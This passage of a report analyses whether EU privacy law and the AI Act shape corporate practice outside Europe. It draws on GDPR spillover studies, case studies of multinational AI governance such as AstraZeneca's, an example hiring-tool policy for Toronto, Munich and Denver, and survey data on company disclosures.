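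Crum is probably right about many applications, but a fragmented market for applications can depend on a few general-purpose models. If a rule changes how a developer trains such a model, every product built on it may inherit the change. The Act's procedural character makes it hard for other governments to copy, because they would be copying an unfinished process. For companies, though, procedures such as documentation and risk management are mostly fixed costs, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected those duties to spread beyond the EU.

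Few governments have copied the Act so far. Anda Bologa of CEPA, an American think tank that studies Europe, names Peru as the clearest case and says Brazil is still debating a similar bill, while Britain, Japan and Singapore prefer lighter rules. Vietnam has since adopted a law with EU features. Bologa accepts that a few large technology companies might still find it cheaper to build a single version to EU specifications, and that their suppliers would then have to meet the same requirements.

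The two effects are connected, however, because the prospect of similar laws elsewhere is one reason to extend the strict version early. In the example with 100,000 applications, a group that put the chance of such laws at one in ten would keep its separate version, because it would save €100,000 and expect to spend only €60,000 on conversion.

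## What privacy law showed about global standards

Economic theory predicts when a company will extend a strict rule to places that do not require it, and researchers can use the GDPR to test that prediction. The regulation requires companies to have a legal justification for using personal data, and gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them. It covers companies that operate in the EU and companies elsewhere that target people there. It generally does not cover an American website's dealings with American visitors, so a site that gives Americans European rights may be an example of the de facto Brussels effect. The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, so researchers can compare what companies did before and after that date.

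### Nearly 700 privacy policies over two years

For *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019. "California effect" is an older American name for the same idea, after the state's strict car emission rules. Of the websites, 357 were popular in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other 336 served Germany or the United Kingdom, then still an EU member, and had to comply with EU privacy law. Outsiders can rarely see what a company does with data, but they can read its privacy policy, and the FTC can act against a company that breaks that policy.

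Software first measured how much new text each policy gained. In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, the American policies gained almost 20% new text on average, far more than at any other time. But 37% of the American sites added nothing between April and July. Over those months, the American policies grew 17% longer and the European ones 60% longer.

The two groups of sites might have been different kinds of business, so Frankenreiter compared 67 services that had one policy for Americans and another for Europeans. Thirty-three of them added noticeably more new text to the European policy than to the American one.

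A revised privacy policy can also leave Americans no better off. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but only European users could exercise the rights it listed to see, correct and delete data. To catch such clauses, Frankenreiter used a hand-coded sample of 246 sites, 150 of them American. The coders noted whether each policy met each of nine GDPR requirements for everybody, nobody or only people in the EU. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask for their data to be erased, but from January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

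By October 2018 the European sites met 6.1 of the nine requirements on average, up from 1.6 in April. The American sites met an average of 3.0 for visitors from the EU and 1.2 for Americans. Of the 150 American sites, 52 met more than half of the requirements for visitors from the EU, but only ten did so for Americans.

Frankenreiter concludes that most American services treat Europeans differently from other users. The hand count supports a narrower claim, since only 58 of the 150 policies favoured Europeans. The other 92 treated everyone alike, but at most ten of those met more than half of the requirements. Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their protections, most reserved some of the improvement for Europeans.

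Frankenreiter also tested whether cost explains why some companies did extend the rules. If it does, sites with mostly European visitors should be more likely to have one policy for everyone, and very large sites less likely, because they can spread the cost of a second version over more users. The share of European visitors made no reliable difference, and larger sites were more likely to have one policy. Frankenreiter estimated that a site with 22 million visits a month had a 24% chance of having one policy, and a similar site with 113 million had a 40% chance. For a dating site of the smaller size, the chance was 81%.

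People who use dating sites have reason to care about secrecy. In the previous section's formula, that concern raises R, the gain from customers' trust, rather than M, the cost of keeping a second version. The estimates rest on only 70 sites across several industries, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Why Google and Facebook misled observers

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies that applied worldwide, but only 18% of the American sites studied rewrote their policies as thoroughly. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter calls the two companies "outliers, not the norm". Many commentators had taken their announcements as proof that companies find it too expensive to separate Europeans from everyone else.

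The cost explanation also fits these two companies badly. They had more engineers than almost anyone, and less well-equipped companies managed to separate European users from American ones. Amazon changed its European policies but not its American one. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, described GDPR rights at length in its German policy but left its American policy unchanged between August 2016 and January 2020. Facebook had another motive. It made its announcement during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. A promise of better privacy for everyone could calm customers and perhaps persuade American legislators that they did not need a new law.

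Facebook's single policy also hid differences in practice. Facebook promised to use face recognition only if users turned it on. Europeans had to turn it on, but a US government complaint alleged that Facebook had switched it on automatically for many Americans. That allegation was part of the case Facebook settled with the FTC in 2019 for $5 billion.

Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved its customers in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American company. Their privacy policy stayed much the same, but they no longer had a contract with the European company through which they might have enforced it. Any group can do this because it chooses which of its companies signs the contract with the customer.

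### What websites do when nobody clicks

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) measured what websites do rather than what companies promise in their privacy policies. In January 2025 they visited the same 525 popular sites from servers in ten countries, without clicking on anything, and counted how many known advertising, analytics and social media trackers each site contacted within a minute. The 420 sites that loaded in every country contacted an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany and Spain and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries. Visitors from the EU therefore met 50.5% fewer trackers. The average was 11.7 in California and 4.2 in Germany.

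The researchers compared the same sites across countries, so differences between companies cannot explain the gap. They still claim only a correlation between a country's law and the amount of tracking there. They also counted connections to trackers, which may delete the data they receive.

Cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, spread further than the protection itself. Of the 420 sites, 119 showed a banner in all ten countries, 68 only in Germany and Spain, and 97 nowhere. Yu and colleagues interpret the 119 as a moderate Brussels effect, but some of those sites may be following local law instead, since all ten countries generally require some notice. On a sample of 36 sites, ignoring the banner instead of accepting tracking cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California, where the law allows tracking until a person objects. The researchers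 conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in Europe.

Copying the EU's text did not bring the same result. South Korea also requires consent in advance, yet only 1.8% of popular South Korean sites showed a banner, while 76% contacted at least one tracker. Yu and colleagues point to enforcement as an explanation. By March 2026 European regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, to companies that lacked a legal basis for using data.

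### Studies that found spillover

Two studies found more influence beyond Europe. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and recorded which outside suppliers, such as advertising networks and analytics services, each site contacted. Under the GDPR a website can share responsibility for what its suppliers do with data, so dropping a supplier reduces the site's risk. The table shows the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

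| Website based | Audience | GDPR applies | Outside suppliers contacted | Suppliers that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside | Outside | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row of the table shows the Brussels effect, which was small and short-lived. By November 2018, the sites in that row contacted more suppliers than before the GDPR. Some may also have acted out of caution, because in 2018 companies outside Europe could not be sure whether the law covered them. Peukert and colleagues do not make a firm causal claim, because they had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced.

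In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) compared companies' privacy policies for American and European users and found that 75% used the same policy for both. They think this is because of the cost of following different standards within one firm. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview about the study of 177 firms, they say the strongest predictor of European-style protection for Americans was a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that a firm's lawyers in Europe may persuade its American lawyers to take the GDPR seriously. An EU office also brings more of a firm's activity under the GDPR, so caution may also play a part.

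### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different things. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's 75% is based on whether two policies have the same text, and identical text can still give Europeans more rights, as Pinterest's does. A weak policy that ignores the GDPR also counts as identical if every user sees it. The 75% is therefore compatible with Frankenreiter's finding that few American sites promised Americans most of what the GDPR requires. The studies disagree about causes, however, since one found a link to cost and the other did not.

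Technical behaviour is easy to vary by country. A site can look up a visitor's country and load fewer trackers for someone in Berlin, which is why the same sites behaved so differently in the ten-country test.

Because suppliers' code is built into a site's pages, a small publisher worried about an advertising network may find it easier to delete the network's code than to run two versions of each page. Peukert and colleagues found that the reductions in suppliers came mostly from less popular sites, which is consistent with this explanation. Large sites have the resources to vary their suppliers by country, and they may gain more from announcing equal rights for everyone. Larger companies can therefore appear more likely to apply one global standard when researchers count promises, but less likely when they count suppliers.

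### California's privacy law in other states

A similar pattern appeared inside the United States. California requires many businesses to show a link that lets people stop the sale of their data. In *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) checked 1,016 sites from five states between January and July 2023. By the end, 581 showed the link in at least one state, and most of those showed it in all five, including Illinois, which had no comparable law. The researchers did not test whether sites honoured requests from Illinois, and the link is the cheapest part of compliance to extend to other states.

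Companies may also withdraw such protection when the law stops requiring it. In January 2023 California raised one of its privacy law's thresholds from 50,000 consumers to 100,000, which released some businesses from the law. Charatan (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, tracked 25,000 sites as they appeared to visitors in California. Of those that had offered the opt-out link before the change, 24% later offered no way to opt out of sale. Some may have stopped selling data, but the drop suggests that many had offered the link only because they had to.

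### Binding corporate rules

Privacy law also lets a group submit its own internal policy to regulators for approval. *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law* (Schwartz and Peifer, 2017) describes the EU's strict limits on sending personal data to countries that protect it poorly. The limits apply even within a group, so its Munich office needs a legal basis to send applicants' files to Toronto. The EU accepts Canada's federal privacy law as adequate, but that law does not protect a pump maker's job applicants, so the group probably needs another legal basis.

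Under Article 47 of the GDPR, a group can adopt binding corporate rules, a privacy policy for data that leaves the EU. The group submits the policy to a national data protection authority, which consults the other authorities before approving it. The rules must bind every participating company and its employees, and give people enforceable rights. They must also provide for training, audits and complaints, and require companies to report local laws that could seriously undermine the rules. A group company in the EU must accept liability for breaches by group companies outside the EU. If the group's Denver office misused a Munich applicant's file, the applicant could bring a claim in Europe instead of suing in Colorado.

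The approval covers only data from the EU. A group may treat everyone's data the same way, but Article 47 does not require it to.

The AI Act has no equivalent of binding corporate rules. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data abroad, so a regulator's approval gives the group permission it would otherwise lack. The AI Act does not require permission to send software from one group company to another. Providers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system, but the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the Code of Practice, but it is a common text, and the EU does not use it to approve a company's own policy. A group with binding corporate rules can still reuse parts of them for AI, especially the audits, the complaints procedure and the agreement on which company pays.

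### Which findings carry over to AI

The best-supported finding is that many companies used location to limit the rights people exercise on request, which they can do at little cost. Companies can limit explanations and human reviews of AI decisions in the same way, so the Toronto group could easily offer them in Munich and give Denver's applicants only what Colorado requires. Large companies' announcements that they will treat everyone alike need the same scrutiny as Facebook's did.

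Having an office in Europe probably matters for AI as it did for privacy, because its effect depends on how a company is organised rather than what technology it uses. A group with lawyers in Munich is more likely to hear about the AI Act in every project meeting than a company that only sells there online. The enforcement evidence also gives reason to doubt that copying the AI Act into national law will change much by itself.

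The size of privacy law's spillover does not carry over to AI, because retraining a model is harder than removing a tracker from a website and restoring it the next month. A European rule on training could therefore have a larger and longer-lasting effect elsewhere than the 2.2% drop in suppliers. Customer demand may matter less in hiring, because job applicants cannot choose the software that ranks their applications the way users can leave a dating site.

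Companies' use of AI is also harder to observe than their web tracking. A researcher can count trackers from a server in Madrid, but cannot see from outside whether a recruiter in Denver reads an application before rejecting it. The AI Act applies in stages, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison like 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Applicant notices are public, though, and anyone who wants to repeat Frankenreiter's comparison for hiring tools should start saving them well before December 2027.

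## How groups adapt one policy to each country

Once a group has decided which safeguards to extend, it has to turn that decision into instructions that local staff, such as a recruiter in Denver, can follow. It has to list its AI systems and the company that runs each one, determine each company's legal role, use shared controls for overlapping duties, and write annexes for the remaining ones. It also needs someone responsible for the result in each country and a rule about who may grant exceptions.

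### A base level and "top ups"

Ettinger (2025), in *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability*, quotes a director at a large German consumer goods company on its common baseline: "we take the EU AI act basically as our base level". The company adds local annexes, which the director called "top ups", where another country's law goes further or requires something different.

Ettinger's study is a master's dissertation at Warwick Business School, based on 16 interviews with 20 people in November and December 2024. Ettinger worked for SAP LeanIX, which sells software for mapping a company's IT systems, and recruited most participants from its customers. About half the people Ettinger approached declined. Most participants were enterprise architects, who plan how a company's systems fit together. Seven interviews were with companies in Germany.

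Three participants knew little about the rules, although the first parts of the AI Act were due to apply in February 2025. An architect at a French consumer goods company could not say how the company ensured compliance. One at a British financial firm did not know whether anyone there had considered the Act. The head of architecture at another German company knew almost nothing about the frameworks for managing generative AI. Lawyers at these firms may have known more, but all three architects worked in teams that approved AI requests or gave guidance on them.

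Staff far from Europe may know even less about regulation. The participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), another interview study, worked close to the AI Act's territory even when their employers had headquarters in the United States or China, and the paper says this probably shaped what they knew.

A German company has good reason to start from the AI Act because it must follow EU law at home, but a parent company in Toronto has less. The phrase "top up" is also misleading, because some annexes have to remove something from the common policy, not just add duties.

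### AstraZeneca and a group of fifty businesses

One of the most detailed published records covers the drug maker AstraZeneca, although it predates the AI Act. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published principles for the ethical use of data and AI. Central staff turned these into a compliance document and an online playbook, and the company set up an advisory service and a board to review high-risk uses. Each business area then wrote its own governance rules, which had to be consistent with the principles.

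In late 2021 AstraZeneca hired an outside firm to audit the result. The work took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, even though the auditors tested no AI system directly. They had no full inventory, so they relied on the business areas to pick the projects to examine. Some staff had still not heard of the compliance document. Researchers thought of risk as harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. When AstraZeneca had bought a system, neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data the supplier had used to train it.

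*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps in a group of more than 50 businesses in retail, hospitality and other industries. The paper does not name the group, but five of its nine authors worked at LVMH, the French luxury company. The parent had issued a charter and offered shared tools, and more than half of the AI systems were joint projects with central staff. Each business had to work out how to comply, and during 2024 the parent was still building a way to check compliance.

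Some businesses tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. Teams that asked which measures suited their project often got no clear answer. Businesses were inconsistent in adjusting systems to local consent rules. The group often had no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and a business could deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group. The researchers based these findings on interviews and documents, and did not examine code or test the models.

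Both groups gave their businesses freedom before they could see what those businesses were doing. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend "visibility over control", meaning that the parent should know where the group uses AI, how it evaluates each system and who evaluates it, without prescribing every step. Their proposed framework, based on one group's experience, combines minimum standards, central tools and local implementation.

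### Listing systems and assigning roles

An AI inventory is hard to compile because people disagree about what counts as AI. One AstraZeneca manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistics. The company stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. Its rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis. For hiring, a group can similarly ask each office which software sorts, scores or rejects candidates, whatever the supplier calls it.

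The entry also has to name the company that builds the tool and the ones that use it. For the ranking tool, it should record that Denver's recruiters sometimes rank candidates for Munich. Otherwise, nobody would notice that Denver might become a deployer under EU law.

Compliance staff can then give each company its role under each law. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, advise companies to record their reasoning and to repeat the exercise when something relevant changes:

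- a supplier replaces the underlying model
- the company modifies or rebrands the system
- the system starts to support a new kind of decision
- a company in the EU gains access to the output

In Ettinger's study, a logistics company had built risk classification into its ordinary process for requesting new software. Its lawyers wrote questions that each application's owner had to answer, and the answers determined whether the company treated the application as low, medium or high risk. This works only if the owner knows what the software does. Another participant found it harder to identify tools that the AI Act covers than to comply with the GDPR.

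### Sorting duties into shared controls and annexes

When two laws have similar requirements, one control can serve both. A record of each version of the ranking tool supports the EU's documentation duties and lets staff in Denver tell a rejected applicant which version was used. When one law is stricter, the group can apply the stricter rule everywhere if the extra cost is small. Colorado's 30-day deadline for explaining rejections is a good candidate because sending a letter sooner costs no more.

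Retention periods are harder to standardize. Colorado's three-year rule for compliance records presumably covers the explanations sent from Denver. EU privacy law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and German employers commonly delete a rejected applicant's file after about six months, when the time for a discrimination claim has passed. A group-wide three-year rule would be hard to defend in Munich, and a six-month rule would break the law in Denver. The group can keep test results, approvals and version records for the same period everywhere, because these don't need to name applicants. The annexes should set the period for applicants' files.

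Differences like these limit what a group-wide audit can check. In *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), three of whom worked at AstraZeneca, distinguish compliance audits from risk audits. Compliance audits compare procedures with the law, while risk audits use open questions to examine how managers identify and control risks. They argue that a multinational cannot always audit every part of itself against the same legal standard, because laws vary, but it can run the same risk audit everywhere and let local managers justify their choices.

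Toronto could therefore ask all three offices how they would notice if the tool began rejecting more women, and leave local lawyers to check each annex against local law. Open questions favour offices that are good at explaining themselves, so the auditors should ask for records as well as answers.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework cover

Many groups organise their shared controls around one of two published frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A company must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must document which ones it applies and justify leaving out the others. An outside body can certify the system.

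The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance with no certificate, and it divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing.

Either framework gives the group terms that aren't specific to one country. The Toronto group can arrange its controls under ISO's headings and note which laws each control helps to satisfy. When a country adopts a new law, compliance staff compare it with the list and write an annex only for the requirements that the existing controls don't meet.

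An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, so it does not show that a particular tool is lawful. The company chooses the certificate's scope, so one for its Toronto software team need not cover hiring in Munich. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. Under the Act, a provider gains a legal presumption of compliance by following harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act.

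In the United States, the legal weight of these frameworks varies by state. Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, named both as benchmarks for a company's risk-management programme. Even if certified, a Denver office would owe applicants everything the replacement law requires. Texas offers a defence to a company that substantially follows the NIST framework, or a similar one, and discovers its own violation through an internal review.

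The frameworks also give limited help with a group's structure. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues point out that NIST provides little guidance on dividing responsibilities across organisations, and that ISO/IEC 42001 assumes abilities that a decentralised organisation may lack. A small subsidiary with no data scientist can formally adopt the standard's policy but be unable to carry out its tests.

### Local owners

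Someone in each country has to put the annex into practice, and groups give that person different amounts of power. *A new organizational role for Artificial Intelligence* (Benjamins, 2020) described a "Responsible AI Champion" for each business unit or country of the Spanish telecoms group Telefónica. The champions would tell colleagues about the company's principles and train them. *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, from the German insurer Allianz, describes AI trust officers with a monitoring role in all of the group's companies.

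Persuasion alone is a weak basis for meeting a legal duty. In the group that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, the influence of central guidance depended heavily on personal relationships and local champions. A country without a champion would get less protection. The local owner in Munich or Denver should therefore have authority to stop a tool, a direct route to the group's AI committee, and time set aside for the job.

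In other published cases, groups divide the work in similar ways. The table draws on company pages, the IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025*, and Sullivan's undergraduate thesis, *AI Regulatory Fragmentation and MNE Strategy* (2025), which relies mainly on company documents.

| Company | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz, insurance | Eight principles, a list of banned uses, and a board that advises top management | A trust officer in each company |
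| Telefónica, telecoms | A governance model for designing, buying and using AI; ethics and compliance teams that oversee it | Champions, whom the company tested in a 2022 pilot |
| Mastercard, payments | One governance team since 2022; a council of senior leaders for potentially high-risk uses | Departments propose uses and act on the team's advice |
| TELUS, Canadian telecoms | A data and trust office that writes policies and training; a platform of approved tools | Data stewards in each business area, who help teams with impact assessments |
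| Microsoft and Salesforce, software | AI products and governance | Storage, routing and controls for EU data |

Allianz's central list of prohibited uses comes closest to a de facto Brussels effect. The uses ruled out in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* include the practices that the AI Act prohibits, so EU bans also shape what Allianz companies outside Europe may do. Allianz's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the insurer's central board as an advisory body that makes recommendations.

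Telefónica applies its model to AI that it buys as well as AI that it builds, which addresses the gap the auditors found at AstraZeneca. When it tested an AI office and champions in 2022, it built on a privacy structure that already made business areas responsible for their own risks. Alburquerque Magán's *What is responsible AI* describes the company's AI ethics and global compliance teams as jointly responsible for putting the model into practice.

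Oracle has gone further than Microsoft and Salesforce by running an isolated cloud for the EU. Sullivan found that all three localised their data handling more than their product features or governance. That fits the cost argument for separate versions, because a company that already controls its data centres can add a European region without retraining a model.

### What companies' own accounts leave out

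The IAPP's profiles of Mastercard and TELUS report no failures. EY, the accounting and consulting network, describes a central inventory with risk ratings and admits that aligning its many member firms was "no small feat", but does not explain what the firms disagreed about or how they settled it. EY also advises clients on AI regulation, so its account is partly advertising. Zurich Insurance's *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* describes an AI council and an architecture board partly as plans.

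The two cases that describe failures in detail had university researchers inside the company. These studies were not fully independent either, since AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate and LVMH staff helped write the other study. Even so, the difference in reported failures probably reflects who studied each company more than how well it governed AI, so AstraZeneca did not necessarily manage its AI worse than companies that published only their successes.

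An organisation chart also cannot show whether a trust officer has ever stopped a project, how many systems are missing from the register, or whether any applicant got a fairer decision. *From Challenges to Success* (Rådberg and Frisell, 2025), a master's thesis based on 18 interviews at 11 multinationals, distinguishes between implementing a practice and internalising it. A subsidiary implements a practice when it visibly carries out the steps, and internalises it when its employees see value in it and commit to it. A Denver recruiter who clicks "reviewed" on fifty rankings in four minutes has implemented human oversight without internalising it. Companies' own accounts of their practices mostly describe implementation.

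### Who may grant exceptions

Local offices will eventually ask to skip a control, so a group needs a rule for who decides. Without one, each office chooses which controls to follow. Mastercard sends anything potentially high-risk to its council. A healthcare company in Ettinger's study has defined which AI uses go to management and which a project team may approve, and it set up a small task force of country managers.

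The Toronto group could let a local owner add safeguards or stop a tool without asking anyone. Only the group committee could relax a common control, in writing and for a fixed period, after a local lawyer has confirmed that no law in that country requires it. Nobody in the group can waive a legal duty.

Suppose Denver has 900 applications waiting and asks to use a new version of the tool before Toronto has finished the bias test. Colorado does not require the test, so the committee could lawfully agree. But if the new version disadvantages women, federal discrimination law still applies, and the record would show that the group chose not to check first. The committee could instead let Denver keep using the old version until the test is done.

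### Contracts inside the group and beyond it

The agreement between the group's companies should give each one an enforceable right to what it needs from the others. Toronto should promise to provide instructions, known limitations, test results, access to logs, and notice before it changes the software. The subsidiaries should promise to use the tool only for its stated purpose and to report problems. Munich also needs the right to suspend the tool without Toronto's permission, because the AI Act will require deployers to do so if they have reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk. If Toronto stores applicants' data on Munich's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract for that too.

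Such an agreement can divide tasks and costs, but as Okoro and Radeljić note, it cannot change each company's role under the AI Act. Toronto would remain the provider even if the contract called Munich the provider. Colorado's rule against indemnities for a company's own discrimination limits the contract further.

Their study is more useful on companies that the Act may not reach. They applied the same business scenarios to South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. An African firm that supplies credit scores to an EU bank probably has duties under the Act itself. Buying a system from a European supplier and using it only at home does not by itself bring an African bank under the Act, but the supplier may still pass on restrictions and monitoring requirements. A company that labels training data for a European provider may have no role under the Act, but the provider will ask in the contract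 for the information it needs from that company.

A subsidiary can be in the weakest position of all when its parent tells it to run a centrally chosen system without giving it the technical file, the supplier's contract or the history of changes. Okoro and Radeljić recommend that group policies specify who owns the inventory, who receives suppliers' notices and who reports incidents.

They also warn suppliers not to treat a customer's demands as a statement of the law. A contract that requires "full AI Act compliance" may impose duties that the Act does not place on the supplier, so they want customers to separate legal requirements from internal preferences. Their own timetable has important high-risk requirements applying from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for uses such as credit scoring to December 2027. A supplier in Lagos whose contract used the old date could owe its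 customer the work more than a year before EU law required it.

The study is based on documents and invented scenarios, without interviews or access to private contracts. It can show how contracts pass on duties, but not how often customers impose those duties or whether they enforce them. Local law, including data protection and financial rules, also applies in all four countries, so a subsidiary described as "bound only by contract" still has legal duties when it uses AI.

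### The works council in Munich

German employees can elect a works council, which has a legal right to a say in some of the employer's decisions. This goes further than the AI Act, which will only require an employer in Munich to inform workers' representatives but lets member states keep stronger protection for workers.

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's consent for guidelines on selecting people for jobs. A 2021 amendment clarified that this also applies when AI draws up the guidelines. The ranking tool's criteria probably count as such guidelines. The council can bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. If the two sides cannot agree on the guidelines, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

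The council also has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, including safeguards that the group might regard as purely protective. For example, the tool may log which recruiter opened each application, for how long, and whether the recruiter overrode the ranking, to prove human oversight. Because these logs also track the recruiters' work, the council may agree to them only if managers cannot use them for performance reviews, or if the system hides recruiters' names.

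In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, largely because the employer could not see what they did there. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had started using them before it finished consulting its works council. A group that launches a shared tool everywhere on the same day therefore takes a risk in Germany and France if it does so while local talks are still going on.

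Managers in Munich must still negotiate after the Toronto office decides to adopt the tool. They can bargain seriously only if Toronto lets them change settings, so the group should decide in advance which features each country can switch off.

### The finished policy for Toronto, Munich and Denver

The table lists the group's controls for its hiring tool. "Common" means the same control applies in all three offices, even if they have different tasks. "Local" means an annex sets the rule.

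| Control | Status | Toronto | Munich | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI systems | Common | Keeps the register | Confirms its entries | Confirms its entries |
| Hiring only with registered tools | Common | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| No emotion recognition and no score changes by race or sex | Common | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Bias test before each new version | Common | Runs the test and shares results | Tests its own applicants' data | Receives the results |
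| Logs and version records | Common | Stores them | Has direct access | Has direct access |
| Explanation within 30 days of rejection | Common | Sends it by choice | Sends it to everyone, beyond its legal duty | Legal duty from January 2027 |
| Exceptions | Common | Group committee decides | May tighten or stop | May tighten or stop |
| Notice before the tool is used | Local | Sentence in the job advertisement | Notice to applicants, from December 2027 | Prominent notice beside the advertisement, from January 2027 |
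| Human check | Local | Spot checks | Trained recruiter checks every ranking, from December 2027 | Review on request |
| Sensitive data for bias tests | Local | Separate form that recruiters cannot see | Only if no other data would work; stays in Munich | Separate voluntary form that recruiters cannot see |
| Applicants' files | Local | Advertisement and application form for three years | About six months, unless a claim is pending | Compliance records for three years |
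| Worker consultation | Local | Any union agreement | Works council's consent before launch | Any union agreement |
| EU assessment and registration | Local | Does the work as provider | Checks that Toronto has finished | Not needed |

Consistent with the cost comparison, the common rows mostly cover software and document work, while the local rows mostly concern people. The explanation letter is the main exception.

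Denver's annex is due first, on 1 January 2027, but Toronto should start talks with the Munich works council alongside work on the annex. The council's conditions on logging could require changes to the software, which are cheaper to make before all three offices depend on it.

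## What surveys and company disclosures show

Case studies such as AstraZeneca's describe a few companies closely. To learn how common those companies' practices are, researchers either survey managers or read what thousands of companies publish. The largest collection of published statements is the AI Company Data Initiative, a joint project of the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the first results, which cover 2,972 companies in 11 industries.

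### How the researchers picked and read the companies

The foundation included more companies from industries where it judged AI riskier for workers and human rights. Within each industry it favoured companies with a high market value and many employees, and it aimed to draw about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. Investors could also nominate companies. The percentages therefore describe listed companies, many of them large, rather than business in general.

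A language model read each company's public documents, such as annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on responsible AI, and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers instructed the model to record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. The researchers also invited companies to correct and add to their entries, but thank only 14 for actively sharing their practices.

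An entry usually records what a company wrote, and a blank means the model found nothing. A company with a careful but unpublished policy therefore looks the same as one with no policy. The researchers also left out a few companies because they found too little information about them, so the sample may lean slightly towards companies that publish more.

### What counts as a framework

About 44% of the companies publish an AI strategy or guidelines, but only 13% say they follow an AI governance code, standard or framework. Of this smaller group, 53% cite the EU AI Act, 12% the NIST framework and 10% ISO/IEC standards. Almost 44% fall in the "other" category, which includes companies' own internal approaches. The shares add up to more than 100% because about a quarter of these companies cite more than one.

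The category combines a law that some companies must obey, standards that any company may adopt, and rules that a company wrote for itself. The data do not count companies with strict internal rules that they never published, so Euronews overstated the finding when it reported that only 13% of companies "have any formal AI governance framework at all". In one place the UNESCO report gives 28.7% instead of 13%, apparently by mistake, since the same page puts the share of companies without such a commitment at nearly nine in ten.

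About 34% of communication companies state that they follow a framework, compared with 27% of information technology companies, 24% of financial companies, just under 10% of industrial companies and 3% of energy companies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO attribute the higher shares in the first three sectors to heavier use of AI. The law may also play a part, since technology companies supply the systems that the AI Act regulates and banks use AI for credit scoring, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

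### From 13% to about 96 companies

The finding that attracted the most attention is that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. Thirteen per cent of the 2,972 companies in the sample is about 386, and 53% of those, about 205, cite the Act. The 47% based outside the EU are therefore about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample.

The 47% also understates how much location matters, because at least 77% of the companies in the sample are outside the EU. If companies everywhere were equally likely to cite the Act, at least 77% of those citing it would be outside the EU too. The table combines the sample's regional totals with Euronews' breakdown of the non-EU companies that cite the Act. Each estimate could be off by a few companies because the published percentages are rounded.

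| Headquarters | Companies in the sample | Companies citing the Act | Share citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Under 676 | About 109 | At least 16% |
| Britain, Switzerland, Norway and other non-EU Europe | At least 126 | About 23 | At most 18% |
| North America | 600 | About 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 1,279 | About 27 | 2% |
| Latin America, Africa and Australasia | 291 | About 8 | 3% |

The 28% figure for Asia must be its share of the citing companies outside the EU. Euronews calls it a "citation rate", but 28% of 1,279 companies is 358, more than the number of citing companies worldwide.

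About 34 American companies cite the Act, making up 35% of the non-EU companies that do, and more than half of them are in information technology. One in five American technology companies in the sample cites the Act, a notable share given that the US president opposes strict AI rules. Very few American companies outside technology mention the Act.

### Why a foreign headquarters does not make compliance voluntary

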